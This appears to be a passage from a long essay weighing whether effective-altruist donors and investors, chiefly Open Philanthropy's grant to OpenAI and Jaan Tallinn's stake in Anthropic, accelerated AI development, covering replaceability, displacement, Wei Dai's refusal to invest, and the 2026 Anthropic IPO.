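These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Moskovitz thought that lesser prizes were common. He had seen many machine-learning companies raise money as easily as other technology start-ups, especially when their founders had strong professional records, as OpenAI's did. The commenter objected that most such companies apply existing methods to new products, whereas OpenAI was trying to advance the methods themselves, which is much less predictable. Moskovitz, who had served on the board of the AI company Vicarious, replied that it was "a pure lab for most of its life" and still raised several rounds, because somebody got excited about its story and because it reached smaller milestones. When it later earned a little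 revenue from robotics, he said, investors valued it less.

Vicarious is the most concrete evidence Moskovitz offered, and it shows that investors will sometimes support a lab with nothing to sell. But it is a single company, which he knew well because it kept finding investors. Directors of a lab that failed to raise its bridging round would have had less experience to draw on. Vicarious could also sell shares, which OpenAI could not do in 2017. OpenAI would have had to create a for-profit company before raising $30 million from investors "at any valuation".

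The urn also leaves out speed, which is the subject of the acceleration charge. Suppose a lab can afford 20 draws a year and waits five years on average for a winning ball. With another $10 million a year it can afford 30 draws, and the average wait falls to three years and four months. The lab is never close to closing, with or without the grant, so it would never need a bridging round, but the grant still brings the result forward by 20 months. For a lab that already makes 200 draws a year, the same grant saves about nine days. The effect of the money on OpenAI's growth therefore depends largely on how much OpenAI was spending at the time, and on whether a shortage of researchers or computing power was holding it back.

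### An earlier for-profit company

The alternative Moskovitz considers most likely, that OpenAI would have raised money from investors sooner, is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the grant had basically no effect on speed. For example, if OpenAI had raised that money in 2018 instead of 2019, it would have changed its legal form, obligations and access to capital a year sooner.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that most of its future work would take place under a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped profit", as Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported with some scorn. The nonprofit's board would govern the company, and only some directors could have a financial interest in it. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) summarises OpenAI's reason, which was that it would need far more money than it had been promised and that investors would provide it only if part of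 the organisation could make a profit. Irpan reluctantly accepted this, but described how others felt betrayed that a lab meant to be independent of profit had changed course.

Starting the commercial phase earlier could have sped OpenAI up by bringing large investments and pressure to release products sooner. In that case, the grant delayed this phase by extending OpenAI's runway, which may be what Moskovitz meant when he hoped it had slowed things down, though he did not explain. An earlier start could also have slowed OpenAI down, because it would have approached investors with less to show and might have received less money on worse terms. For the grant to have had no effect, these effects would have to roughly cancel out, and Moskovitz gave no reason to expect that.

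He could still be right that the grant did not speed up OpenAI. But he can't show this by treating investors' money as interchangeable with Open Philanthropy's, because a nonprofit funded by grants acts differently from a company that has investors to repay.

Without the grant, OpenAI's board would also have been different. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created the capped-profit company. If Open Philanthropy had declined to make the grant and OpenAI had created the company earlier, it would probably have done so without him. Nobody has shown that he affected the cap on profits or the nonprofit's control, so his involvement is at most a possible benefit of the grant. Still, a defender of the grant who believes that he did influence them also believes that the grant made a difference that mattered.

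### A smaller effect from money than from staff

In July 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who had no money at stake in the grant and would later press Tallinn about Anthropic, raised a more limited version of the argument. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), Ellen asked EA Forum readers what would have happened if supporters of AI safety had not funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

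Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence. He thought the $30 million itself had mattered far less than the work of people from the movement who had taken jobs at OpenAI. He guessed that people with motives like theirs had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and called the money's contribution "relatively tiny". He added that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant.

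Another reader, NickLaing, objected that contributing even 0.001 percent to the race could outweigh the benefits. Greenblatt replied that a race 0.001 percent faster would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, though he thought the real acceleration was probably much larger. NickLaing liked the comparison but said his instinct was to reject the trade at 0.1 percent. If advanced AI were ten years away, a 0.001 percent acceleration would bring it less than an hour sooner, and a 0.1 percent acceleration just under four days sooner.

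Given Greenblatt's estimates, someone could accept that the money changed little and still worry about the grant. Suppose that 1 percent of the staff he had in mind joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy's support made it look like a safety organisation, and that each staff member contributed equally to the acceleration. The grant would then have brought AI forward by 2 to 11 days through recruitment alone, which is around or above the point where NickLaing would have refused the trade. Nobody knows whether the true share was zero, 1 percent or 10 percent.

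### Tallinn on Anthropic

Tallinn made the replacement argument more confidently. In a comment on Ellen's 2025 essay criticising Anthropic and its backers, he wrote that people often asked him why he invested in AI if it worried him. They usually implied, wrongly in his view, that without his money AI would not happen, or not nearly as fast. He argued that well-known founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative worlds he could imagine, venture capital firms fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff.

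Ellen was not persuaded at first. He thought that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if Tallinn and Moskovitz had stayed out of its Series A, and that it could have lost much of its base if the wider AI safety community had also withheld support. He recognised that the community would then have alienated Anthropic's founders and given up its influence over them, as well as any profits. He would still have preferred people to coordinate to prevent another company building AGI from getting started.

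Tallinn answered that the founders "certainly would not have had harder time" setting up the company or raising an equivalent sum, perhaps even at a better valuation. He was unsure, but thought it plausible that being able to point to "aligned" investors, who shared the founders' concern about safety, had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. As he understood it, the founders had simply not wanted venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a large part in their early strategy.

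After Tallinn's clarification, Ellen gave up much of his claim about the money. He said venture capital firms were already interested enough at the time, the year before ChatGPT, that Anthropic would probably have raised "a few hundred millions anyway". The whole Series A came to $124 million, so he was conceding that investors would probably have supplied at least that much. That is the first premise of the replacement argument and most of the second.

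In the same reply, he argued that who invested still mattered in other respects, because people could reasonably take an investment as an endorsement of the company, and because investing could make it socially harder for the investor to criticise the company later. He asked whether Tallinn could publish any concerns about a start-up before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could make up their own minds. Tallinn agreed that an investment could signal endorsement. He wrote that this had given him pause at the time, but that when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, that world did not seem obviously better.

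Ellen's concession carries some weight because he was a critic with no reason to flatter Anthropic's backers. But he offered no evidence of his own and had only found the lead investor's account plausible. Tallinn did not name the other companies founded by former OpenAI staff, and it matters when they raised money. Funding raised after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is weak evidence of what investors would have paid in May 2021, when far fewer people expected large language models to make money.

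Tallinn's explanation of the founders' choice also weakens another part of his argument. If they could have raised venture capital but turned it down because of what it would do to their strategy, they expected it to change how the company behaved. Tallinn also said that the valuation might have been better with venture capital, which would mean the founders gave up more of the company to avoid it. To take invented figures, suppose Anthropic could raise $124 million by selling 20 percent of the company to sympathetic investors or 10 percent to venture capitalists. Founders who chose the sympathetic investors would be giving up an extra tenth of the company to have them. If Tallinn is right, the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, but would have had difficulty finding another investor like him.

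That conclusion is not necessarily a problem for him. An investor who displaces more demanding shareholders may do some good, and Tallinn's policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He can claim these benefits and still call his money replaceable if he thinks that, with other investors, Anthropic would have grown about as fast but been run differently, or its profits would have been spent on other things.

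### If every like-minded funder declined

Unlike Moskovitz, Tallinn conceded that his critics' complaint was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), which roughly tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. He said he used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies for a whole group of similar people instead of individual acts.

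The replacement argument can be true of each investor in a group but false of the group as a whole. Suppose a lab needs one backer, and ten worried investors are each willing to fund it. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have had the money without her. But if all ten refused and nobody else was interested, the lab would get nothing.

How far this objection applies to Anthropic depends on who would have replaced Tallinn. If the replacement had been Moskovitz or another investor who shared Tallinn's fears, the group could have stopped the round by refusing together. If ordinary venture capitalists had replaced him, a collective refusal by worried investors would have changed only the list of shareholders, since most venture capitalists don't believe that AI threatens humanity. Tallinn expected to be replaced by ordinary venture capitalists, so on his own view of the facts he may have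 conceded more than he needed to. The objection has more force against Moskovitz's suggestion that OpenAI's original funders would have committed more, since at least some of them, Musk above all, had given money because they were worried about AI.

Tallinn had borrowed the idea partly from a comment by Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on decision theory who had turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he did not endorse this use of it. He suspected that different people's decisions are hardly linked in the way the theory requires, because people differ in their attitudes to risk and money, their ethics and their views about AI safety. He had declined to invest mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought would increase the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about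 the company.

None of Dai's reasons depends on whether another investor would have taken his place. They resemble George's reasons for refusing to make chemical weapons, and they challenge the argument's moral premise that people are responsible only for the difference they make. Someone could accept all of Tallinn's factual claims about the venture capital market in 2021 and still decline to invest for Dai's reasons.

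### Two men judging their own decisions

Moskovitz and Tallinn had good access to the facts and strong reasons to interpret them in their own favour. Moskovitz consulted old correspondence that outsiders cannot see, but he also relied on Karnofsky, who had the same decision to defend. Tallinn knew Anthropic's founders, but he also owned shares in the company and had to answer people who thought he had helped build what he feared.

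Moskovitz said that influence on a board is difficult to prove, which weakened the other main defence of his grant. Tallinn volunteered that investors like him might have helped with recruiting. These admissions make it unlikely that the two men were merely reciting excuses. But the admissions don't correct for a more ordinary bias, people's tendency to see the alternatives to their own past choices as unattractive or impossible.

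Neither defence gives the details that 80,000 Hours had advised people to find out before relying on replaceability. Moskovitz named Musk and the other early donors but did not cite a new offer from any of them. Tallinn referred to venture capitalists in general. Anthropic's founders would know which firms approached them in early 2021 and what those firms offered. Tallinn explained why the founders had preferred other investors, but he presented this as his own model of their thinking.

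## Investing to displace less careful investors

Tallinn first cited the presence of other investors as a reason to invest, and later to excuse having invested. He thought that if somebody was going to buy a lab's shares anyway, the buyer should be someone who worried about AI. This is displacement, which means taking up room in a funding round so that an investor who cares less about safety doesn't get it. Investors who make this argument accept that others would have funded the lab, but believe the lab would have used their money differently.

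### What Tallinn thought had failed

Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that his strategy had been "to displace money that doesn't care". He had mixed feelings about its main result, Anthropic. He said it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also "proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up the race.

He also said that "Plan A failed", complaining that the labs' leaders worried about AI in private but publicly avoided any step that would deal with the problem. Shortly before, the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

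Tallinn still thought well of Anthropic. He called it "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, and said that it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he had lost hope that careful companies with sympathetic investors would be enough. He thought the leading labs were moving so fast that even conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. He was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing this work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

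Tallinn still defended the investments in 2024, when he told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that he invested in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who did not care. He said he tried not to accelerate the companies and so was "always like a small investor". When Hsu asked whether he visited Anthropic and yelled at its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try because it wouldn't work.

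Tallinn made more modest claims about the influence of investors like himself in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), recorded in late April. He said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic and its board grew, and that it was hard to follow events there without living nearby. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Tallinn said he had not, at least not directly. But he regarded the delay as the first serious exception to his rule that AI companies would not restrain themselves, and he had become slightly more hopeful that a lab could.

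Tallinn also said in that interview that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had for a while hoped to build a comfortable lead and then stop, using the time to make AI safer. According to Tallinn, this plan no longer worked once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, had been created. This counts against his own investment in Anthropic. In 2023 he had worried that the company might add to the competition, and now he listed it among those that had made it impossible for a leader to pause. Displacing less careful investors doesn't solve this problem, because Anthropic is an additional competitor whoever owns its shares. Tallinn can avoid responsibility for that only by claiming that Anthropic would have existed without him.

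### Whether displacement works

A careful investor can displace a careless one only if the funding round has limited room. If the founders are selling a fixed number of shares, the careless investor can't buy the ones that the careful investor takes. If the round has no firm limit, the founders can accept both offers, so the careful investor's money adds to the lab's funding without keeping the careless investor out.

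The founders' reluctance to take venture capital in 2021, as Tallinn described it, suggests that there was a limit. If so, the founders were mainly responsible for keeping careless investors out. Tallinn and the other sympathetic investors made that choice easier, which is a smaller contribution than the word "displace" implies.

The displaced investor still has money to spend, as Todd's point about displaced job applicants implies, and may put it into a rival lab less careful than Anthropic. Few such labs existed in 2021, which supports Tallinn's case. But he also said that venture capitalists had funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff, so a displaced investor could have funded one of those instead.

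According to Forbes, as reported in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic across the Series A and Series B. He therefore supplied less than half of the $124 million Series A, though he led it. Sources disagree about the company's value at the time. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites an estimate of about $461 million, Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million, and Wei Dai, who turned down the round, remembered $1 billion. At those values, the whole $60 million would have bought only about 6 to 13 percent of the company.

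That fits his rule of being a small investor, but the rule limits what displacement can achieve. An investor who takes a tenth of a company keeps at most a tenth of it from less careful investors. He can take more only by providing more of the money, which brings him closer to causing the acceleration he wants to avoid. Leading a round also tends to have a larger effect than the money alone, because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and gives others the confidence to join.

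Displacing less careful investors can have mattered only in Anthropic's first few years, because investors with no particular concern about AI now own much of the company. Google had invested $300 million by April 2023. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the total raised at more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The whole Series A was about a tenth of 1 percent of that sum.

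Those years may have been important. The best example is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude, which Tallinn described to Semafor. Investors in a hurry for revenue might have pressed the company to release it sooner, and an earlier chatbot might have started the commercial race that began after ChatGPT. But Tallinn did not claim that shareholders had influenced the decision, and FTX, which held non-voting shares, had by then invested far more than he had.

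### What gives an investor a voice

Tallinn's other purpose, having a voice, requires votes or access to the people in charge. Dai recalled that the investment offered to him went through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool several investors' money and hold their shares. The vehicle's manager would have voted in place of investors like him, and Dai did not know the manager as someone very concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. When he asked about this, he was told that such arrangements were common among start-ups. He accepted that but was not reassured, because other structures let investors vote for themselves.

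Dai had considered whether Anthropic was inviting worried people to invest so that they could hold it to account, but the voting arrangement made him doubt it. He concluded that the company apparently wanted the implicit endorsement of people known for caring about AI safety. He inferred this motive from the terms of the offer, but sympathetic founders might have offered the same terms because they wanted patient investors or wanted to share the profits with people they liked. Whatever the motive, people who invested on these terms could influence the company only if the founders were willing to listen.

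As the lead investor, Tallinn was in a stronger position. He could have joined the board, but he told Manifold that he refused because he saw a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted on the board instead, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy. This was a sensible compromise, but it shows that an investor can find it hard to work inside a lab while pressing for outside restraint.

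He has described the remaining benefit as access. CzechCrunch quotes him as telling Äripäev that he invests in AI companies simply to be present and talk to people. An investor needs very few shares to have such conversations, and other people can have them without any, as Karnofsky did through his friendships with OpenAI researchers before he joined its board.

Anthropic's later governance makes the value of displacement even less clear. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have the right to appoint a majority of the directors. If they use that power independently, shareholders have less influence, and keeping careless ones out achieves less. If the trustees mostly defer to the company's executives, as some critics suspect, big shareholders may have more influence, but those are now companies that have invested far more than Tallinn.

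### Investing in AI and giving away the proceeds

In his 2025 exchange with Ellen, Tallinn gave another reason to invest. He summarised his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety" and said he was open to improving it. He added that any improvement would have to account for three facts: well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, he gives away more when he is richer, and his giving is needed more in worlds where AI progresses faster.

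In this argument, Tallinn displaces other investors' profits rather than their influence. If a venture firm had bought the shares instead, its partners and clients would have kept the gains. Because Tallinn bought them, the gains can pay for safety research and campaigns for regulation. The argument doesn't depend on him having any voice in Anthropic, so most of the objections above don't apply to it. But it does depend on his first point. If his investment sped up AI progress, it also made the dangerous worlds more likely, and his donations would partly go towards repairing damage he had caused.

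His third point treats Anthropic shares as a kind of insurance. Suppose AI is equally likely to develop slowly or fast, and a dollar spent on safety does one unit of good in the slow future and three in the fast one. A dollar invested in an index fund will be worth $1 in either future, so it does one or three units of good, an average of two. A dollar invested in Anthropic will be worth nothing in the slow future and $2 in the fast one, so it does zero or six units, an average of three. Both investments have the same expected return in dollars, but the Anthropic shares do 50 percent more good on average because they pay out when money is most useful.

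The insurance works only if the investor can sell in time. Tallinn admitted that illiquidity, the difficulty of turning private shares into cash, was "a big constraint" on his philanthropy, and that his policy did not work too well if dangerous AI came very soon. If, in the example, half of the fast futures arrive before he can sell, the Anthropic shares produce an average of only 1.5 units of good, while the index fund, which he can sell at any time, still produces two. His policy works best if AI develops quickly but leaves him enough time to sell.

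Other donors' shareholdings also weaken the insurance. Much of the money that donors worried about AI expect to give away is now in Anthropic shares. If Anthropic does well, all of these donors get rich, and they will have funded the best projects already, so each additional dollar achieves less. Tallinn's dollars would be scarcer, and probably more useful, if Anthropic had failed and the danger came from another company.

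An investor can also get much of this insurance without funding a lab. Shares in Google, or in companies that make AI chips, tend to rise when AI does well, and a buyer on the stock market pays the previous owner rather than the company. Such purchases give a lab little help and no special endorsement, and the buyer can sell at any time. But the shares are very unlikely to match the return on an early stake in a successful start-up.

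Anthropic's shares sold at $83 each in its IPO, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and began trading on 19 November 2026. They closed at about $97 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion if shares it has promised are included, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). CzechCrunch reported that Tallinn's stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he had paid. Even if a dollar given to AI safety in 2021 did 50 times as much good as a dollar will do in 2027, he would do about five times as much good by investing first, assuming he sells at around the offer price and gives it all away.

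He told Manifold that the world probably spent less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with about $1 trillion on building AI infrastructure and the training it supports. By that estimate, his stake could pay for more than 15 years of safety work at the current rate of spending. Few philanthropic investments have probably produced so much potential funding for their own cause, and this is the best argument that his policy worked.

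Whether he was following the policy in 2021 is less clear. NDTV Profit relays a CNBC report, based on unnamed people familiar with the investment, that he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. If so, he invested mainly to support a careful lab, and the huge sum now available for safety work was a lucky consequence. The result can still be good, but one winning stake is weak evidence that investing in dangerous companies is a sound way to raise money, since we can infer little from it about what such investors should expect on average.

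Most of this wealth had not reached any charity by late November 2026.

| Holder | Holding or commitment at the offer price | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $15.6 billion | Unable to sell for several months |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Pledge to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion | Pledge not legally binding |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Undisclosed | Shares moved to a nonprofit in 2025 |
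| Anthropic | 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, about $75 billion | Fund planned |
| Employees | Undisclosed; Anthropic matches their gifts of shares | Many unable to sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

The founders' pledge is by far the largest item for which a value is known. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reported that the pledge is not legally binding, according to Anthropic's share-offering documents, and that none of the money had been distributed. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion, so they have some cash to give. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports the restrictions on employees and the transfer by Moskovitz and Tuna, whose spokesperson said that they did not want to profit personally. The transfer prevents them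 from keeping their gains, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit has spent any of them.

Anthropic's own fund gives the public less assurance than a foundation would. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, it will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. US law requires foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year and file public tax returns, but does not require this of such a company. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

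Tallinn has been giving for years, so his intentions are easier to believe than a new donor's. Ellen noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of Tallinn's money, had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn replied that about half of his philanthropy did not appear there. If that means he gave away about $80 million in 2024, his Anthropic stake would last around 190 years at that pace. To carry out his policy while the money can still affect how AI develops, he would have to give many times faster than he ever has.

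### Dai's refusal

Unlike Tallinn, Dai chose not to invest in Anthropic. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from *The Big Blob of Compute*, a private document Amodei wrote before Anthropic existed. He did not think starting another lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's key people were likely to be careful enough, and he did not want to suggest otherwise by investing.

The case for refusing to invest is strongest when the replacement argument is true, because an easily replaced investor gives a lab little except approval. Hoffman had made a similar argument about the OpenAI grant. A venture capital firm could have supplied Dai's money, but its investment would not have shown safety-minded engineers that one of their own trusted the company. So someone who thinks Anthropic is dangerous can accept everything Tallinn says about its ability to raise money and treat that as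 a reason not to invest.

Tallinn told Manifold that lab leaders who acknowledge the risk of extinction find it easier to recruit, because many talented researchers take the risk seriously and see such leaders as more legitimate. He suggested that Meta's very large offers to AI researchers were at least some evidence that labs dismissive of the risk have to pay more. If a reputation for concern is worth that much, investors known for their concern may help a lab more through their approval than through their money. Their approval may also speed up the lab's progress, since the researchers it attracts can make models more powerful as well as safer.

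One reader told Dai that he could have invested and publicly stated that it was not an endorsement. The reader argued that his stake would have been tiny compared with Anthropic's other funding, and that most investors would not have noticed his absence. Another reader disagreed, arguing that early investors are harder to replace than later ones and that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety-minded people seemed to approve of the company. This reader added that an investor who criticised Anthropic would probably be left out of later rounds, and that anyone with a large stake would lose money by supporting regulation that hurt the company.

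Tallinn is a partial counterexample to the last two claims. He owned Anthropic shares when he told Semafor that he was not sure the company should be doing this work, and he has campaigned for limits on AI that could reduce its value. But he was already rich, so he had less to fear from exclusion, and he had turned down the board seat to protect his independence. A less wealthy or less stubborn investor might have kept quiet. Dai was also worried about his judgement, not just his freedom to speak, and a disclaimer does not stop an investor from gradually seeing his own company more favourably.

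Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted passing up a return of about 350 times his money, since he could have done so much good with it. He said he did not, because he found it hard to identify people or projects that he could be confident would not do more harm than good, and he had often regretted directing resources to others. He thought investing in Anthropic in order to donate could be justified only if the donations were at least clearly beneficial overall.

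This challenges Tallinn's policy, which assumes that money for AI safety helps. Tallinn shares some of the doubt. He told Manifold that people in the field can be much more confident of having an impact than of having a good one, because research meant to make AI safer has often made it more capable. He still gives, through a process that compares several people's assessments of each grant, while Dai treats the uncertainty as a reason not to take a known risk in exchange for money he might misuse. Tallinn's approach makes sense for a donor who thinks that somebody has to pay for the work, but he can't count every dollar of his gains as a benefit to weigh against any harm the investment did.

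Nobody deciding in 2021 whether to work for Anthropic could have learned anything from Dai's refusal to invest, since he did not mention it publicly until about 2023. He had kept quiet because he learned of Amodei's views from a private document and thought it bad manners to discuss them. He had avoided lending the company his name, but the public could see only the sympathetic investors who accepted.

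### Choosing for oneself or for everyone alike

Tallinn conceded that functional decision theory favoured his critics. He meant that he should ask what would happen if everyone in a similar position followed his rule, not just what would happen if he alone stepped aside.

Dai thought people were too different for their choices to be linked in this way. He suspected that one person's choices are tied only to those of a tiny group, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". He preferred ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

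Another participant added that functional decision theory can link a person's choice only to the choices of others who also use it. If Tallinn declined to invest because of the theory, investors who had never heard of it would carry on as before. A third thought that the link could be partial, so that people who reason somewhat alike would count somewhat in the calculation. On that view, the result depends on how similar the potential investors in Anthropic were. Tallinn had observed that his policy resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, which suggests a connection, but he and Dai chose differently despite sharing many fears, so the connection may have been weak.

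Tallinn's concession does not depend on settling this, because ordinary influence is enough to make one prominent investor's choice partly a choice for a group. Investors watch one another, and he was the lead investor in a round that included other people worried about AI. If he had declined and said why, some of them might have declined too because they respected his judgement. He could also have called them. He did discuss the problem of signalling approval with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had first convinced him that AI was dangerous, and with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares.

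### Publishing concerns before investing

Ellen proposed that investors publish their concerns before investing, which is a way to fund a lab without endorsing it. He thought such a list would inform engineers who were thinking of joining and might also help people hold the executives to account later.

The timing is the most useful part of the idea. Before investing, the investor has no shares that could lose value and no position to defend, so readers have more reason to trust what he writes. A list from 2021 would also have recorded what Tallinn feared about Anthropic, and people could now compare those fears with what the company has done.

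Tallinn did not say whether he would adopt the proposal. He answered the more general question of how often he had such concerns, saying he could not remember any case outside AI. He thought this helped explain why so many venture capitalists dismiss the risks of AI, since they are used to assuming that a successful start-up is good for the world.

A company might refuse money from an investor who was about to list its dangers. The more easily it can find other investors, the less reason it has to accept his criticism, so an investor who believes his money is replaceable should expect little bargaining power. Anthropic's founders may have been an exception. If they preferred sympathetic investors to venture capitalists, as Tallinn believed, they might have accepted some public criticism to keep them. Tallinn was probably in a better position to insist on this than anyone else in the round.

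## The case that effective altruists sped up AI

Most people who say that effective altruists sped up AI blame the movement's ideas, people and reputation more than its money. The replacement argument applies only to what another funder could have supplied. Even if Moskovitz and Tallinn are right about the money, the movement could still have brought advanced AI forward by years.

### From one grant to three labs

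In June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, a Twitter argument about how to criticise effective altruism drew in Moskovitz and then continued on the EA Forum. Commenters disagreed about whether donors should help capable friends directly, for instance by buying them a laptop, or leave such decisions to professional grantmakers. One advised caution because of the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each fund a risky project, it goes ahead once the most optimistic of them agrees, even when the others have good reasons to refuse.

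A critic replied that AI capabilities were probably the most dangerous thing anyone could fund, and that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million without much objection from the community. The critic thought it made no sense to worry about the curse over a laptop while trusting funders who had made that grant. A defender of the grantmakers partly agreed. This person guessed that they would not have made the grant themselves and saw a lot of potential downside in unrestricted money, but added that they were probably missing context.

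Neither of them asked whether OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. The critic was questioning the funders' judgement, and the replacement argument only partly answers that criticism, because a funder who pays for something dangerous without checking whether others would have paid is just lucky if it turns out they would have.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, made a much broader charge. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, and Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used it. Lightcone decided to close it in early 2023, partly because he had come to doubt that the community he was supporting was good for the world. He and his colleague Ben Pace published their internal messages about the decision in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

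In a message of 26 January, Habryka wrote that ideas about AI alignment, the EA community and the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong) had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He added that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning how soon advanced AI arrives, but he didn't estimate the effect in years.

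Those words are Habryka's alone, although people often credit them to both men. Pace's message was about where the community's resources went. He listed OpenAI and Anthropic alongside FTX as projects that did not seem to follow principles he cared about, such as integrity and truth-seeking. He also complained that Dario Amodei was receiving orders of magnitude more money and talent than others in the alignment field while barely explaining his views on alignment.

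Habryka held much of this view before FTX failed. In October 2022 he wrote that people concerned about the risks of AGI seemed responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI". He suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better at building it than the average AI researcher. He thought it somewhat less likely that the movement attracts people who are unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas. If that second explanation is right, many of these people might have done well in AI without hearing about its dangers, and the movement sped up AI less than their achievements suggest.

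The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's passage about the three labs in the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, crediting it to "habryka, Ben Pace". He accepted the claim but gave it "a different valence", congratulating the movements on their remarkable influence. He also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice, for a reason unrelated to funding. He argued that the more they talk about catastrophe, the more AI becomes a matter for national security officials, who will not handle it as the Doomsters hope.

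Cowen's agreement adds little evidence. He pointed out that Anthropic was raising $5 billion and intended to outdo OpenAI, which shows that the company was competing hard by then. He offered nothing new on how the labs began or whether they would have appeared without the movement.

### What another investor could not have supplied

Some critics point to introductions and meetings. According to Ellen, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who then became its first major investor. In an EA Forum thread from 2023 or later, a critic traced OpenAI to fears about superintelligence, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and a closed-door conference that effective altruists had organised.

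The replacement argument doesn't cover any of this. A defender could similarly argue that someone else would have introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel or another rich investor. That is plausible, because founders usually have several ways to reach investors, but the defender would have to show that it was true when far fewer investors took AGI seriously. A conference is probably harder to replace than an introduction, because it brings many people together at once.

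The critic in that thread wrote that Open Philanthropy's money "got it going", but almost immediately conceded that OpenAI might have managed anyway. Another participant had the impression that the money was a small and easily replaced part of what OpenAI raised. The critic replied that this was certainly Open Philanthropy's position, but that the grant had still legitimised OpenAI and the movement's ideas had helped to create it.

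They then tried to estimate how much the ideas had mattered. The sceptical participant thought the movement had made OpenAI's founding perhaps 5 percent more likely. The critic said more than 50 percent, because OpenAI probably would not have happened without the fears of AGI that the movement popularised. These figures are closer than they look. If the ideas raised OpenAI's chances by 5 percent, its chance without them would have been about 95 percent of its actual chance. If they raised its chances by exactly 50 percent, its chance without them would still have been two thirds of its actual chance. The critic's claim that OpenAI probably would not have existed without the ideas requires them to have at least doubled its chances.

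A second charge concerns the founders' motives. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues that people who believe in AGI are driving progress towards it more than financial incentives or competition between countries are. If the three labs closed, nobody else might pursue the idea, as happens with many great start-up ideas. The replacement argument doesn't address this charge, because another investor in Tallinn's place would not supply a founder who believes that AGI is possible and urgent.

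But it isn't clear how much of that belief came from people worried about AI. One reader of Habryka's messages listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. People also disagree about what the believers want. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one participant thought that Anthropic built powerful models partly for alignment research and even more to gain influence over other labs. Another asked why nobody had mentioned the simpler possibility that Anthropic wanted to build a godlike AI before anyone else did. If that was the main motive, the founders' ambition may have contributed more to Anthropic's creation than concern about safety did.

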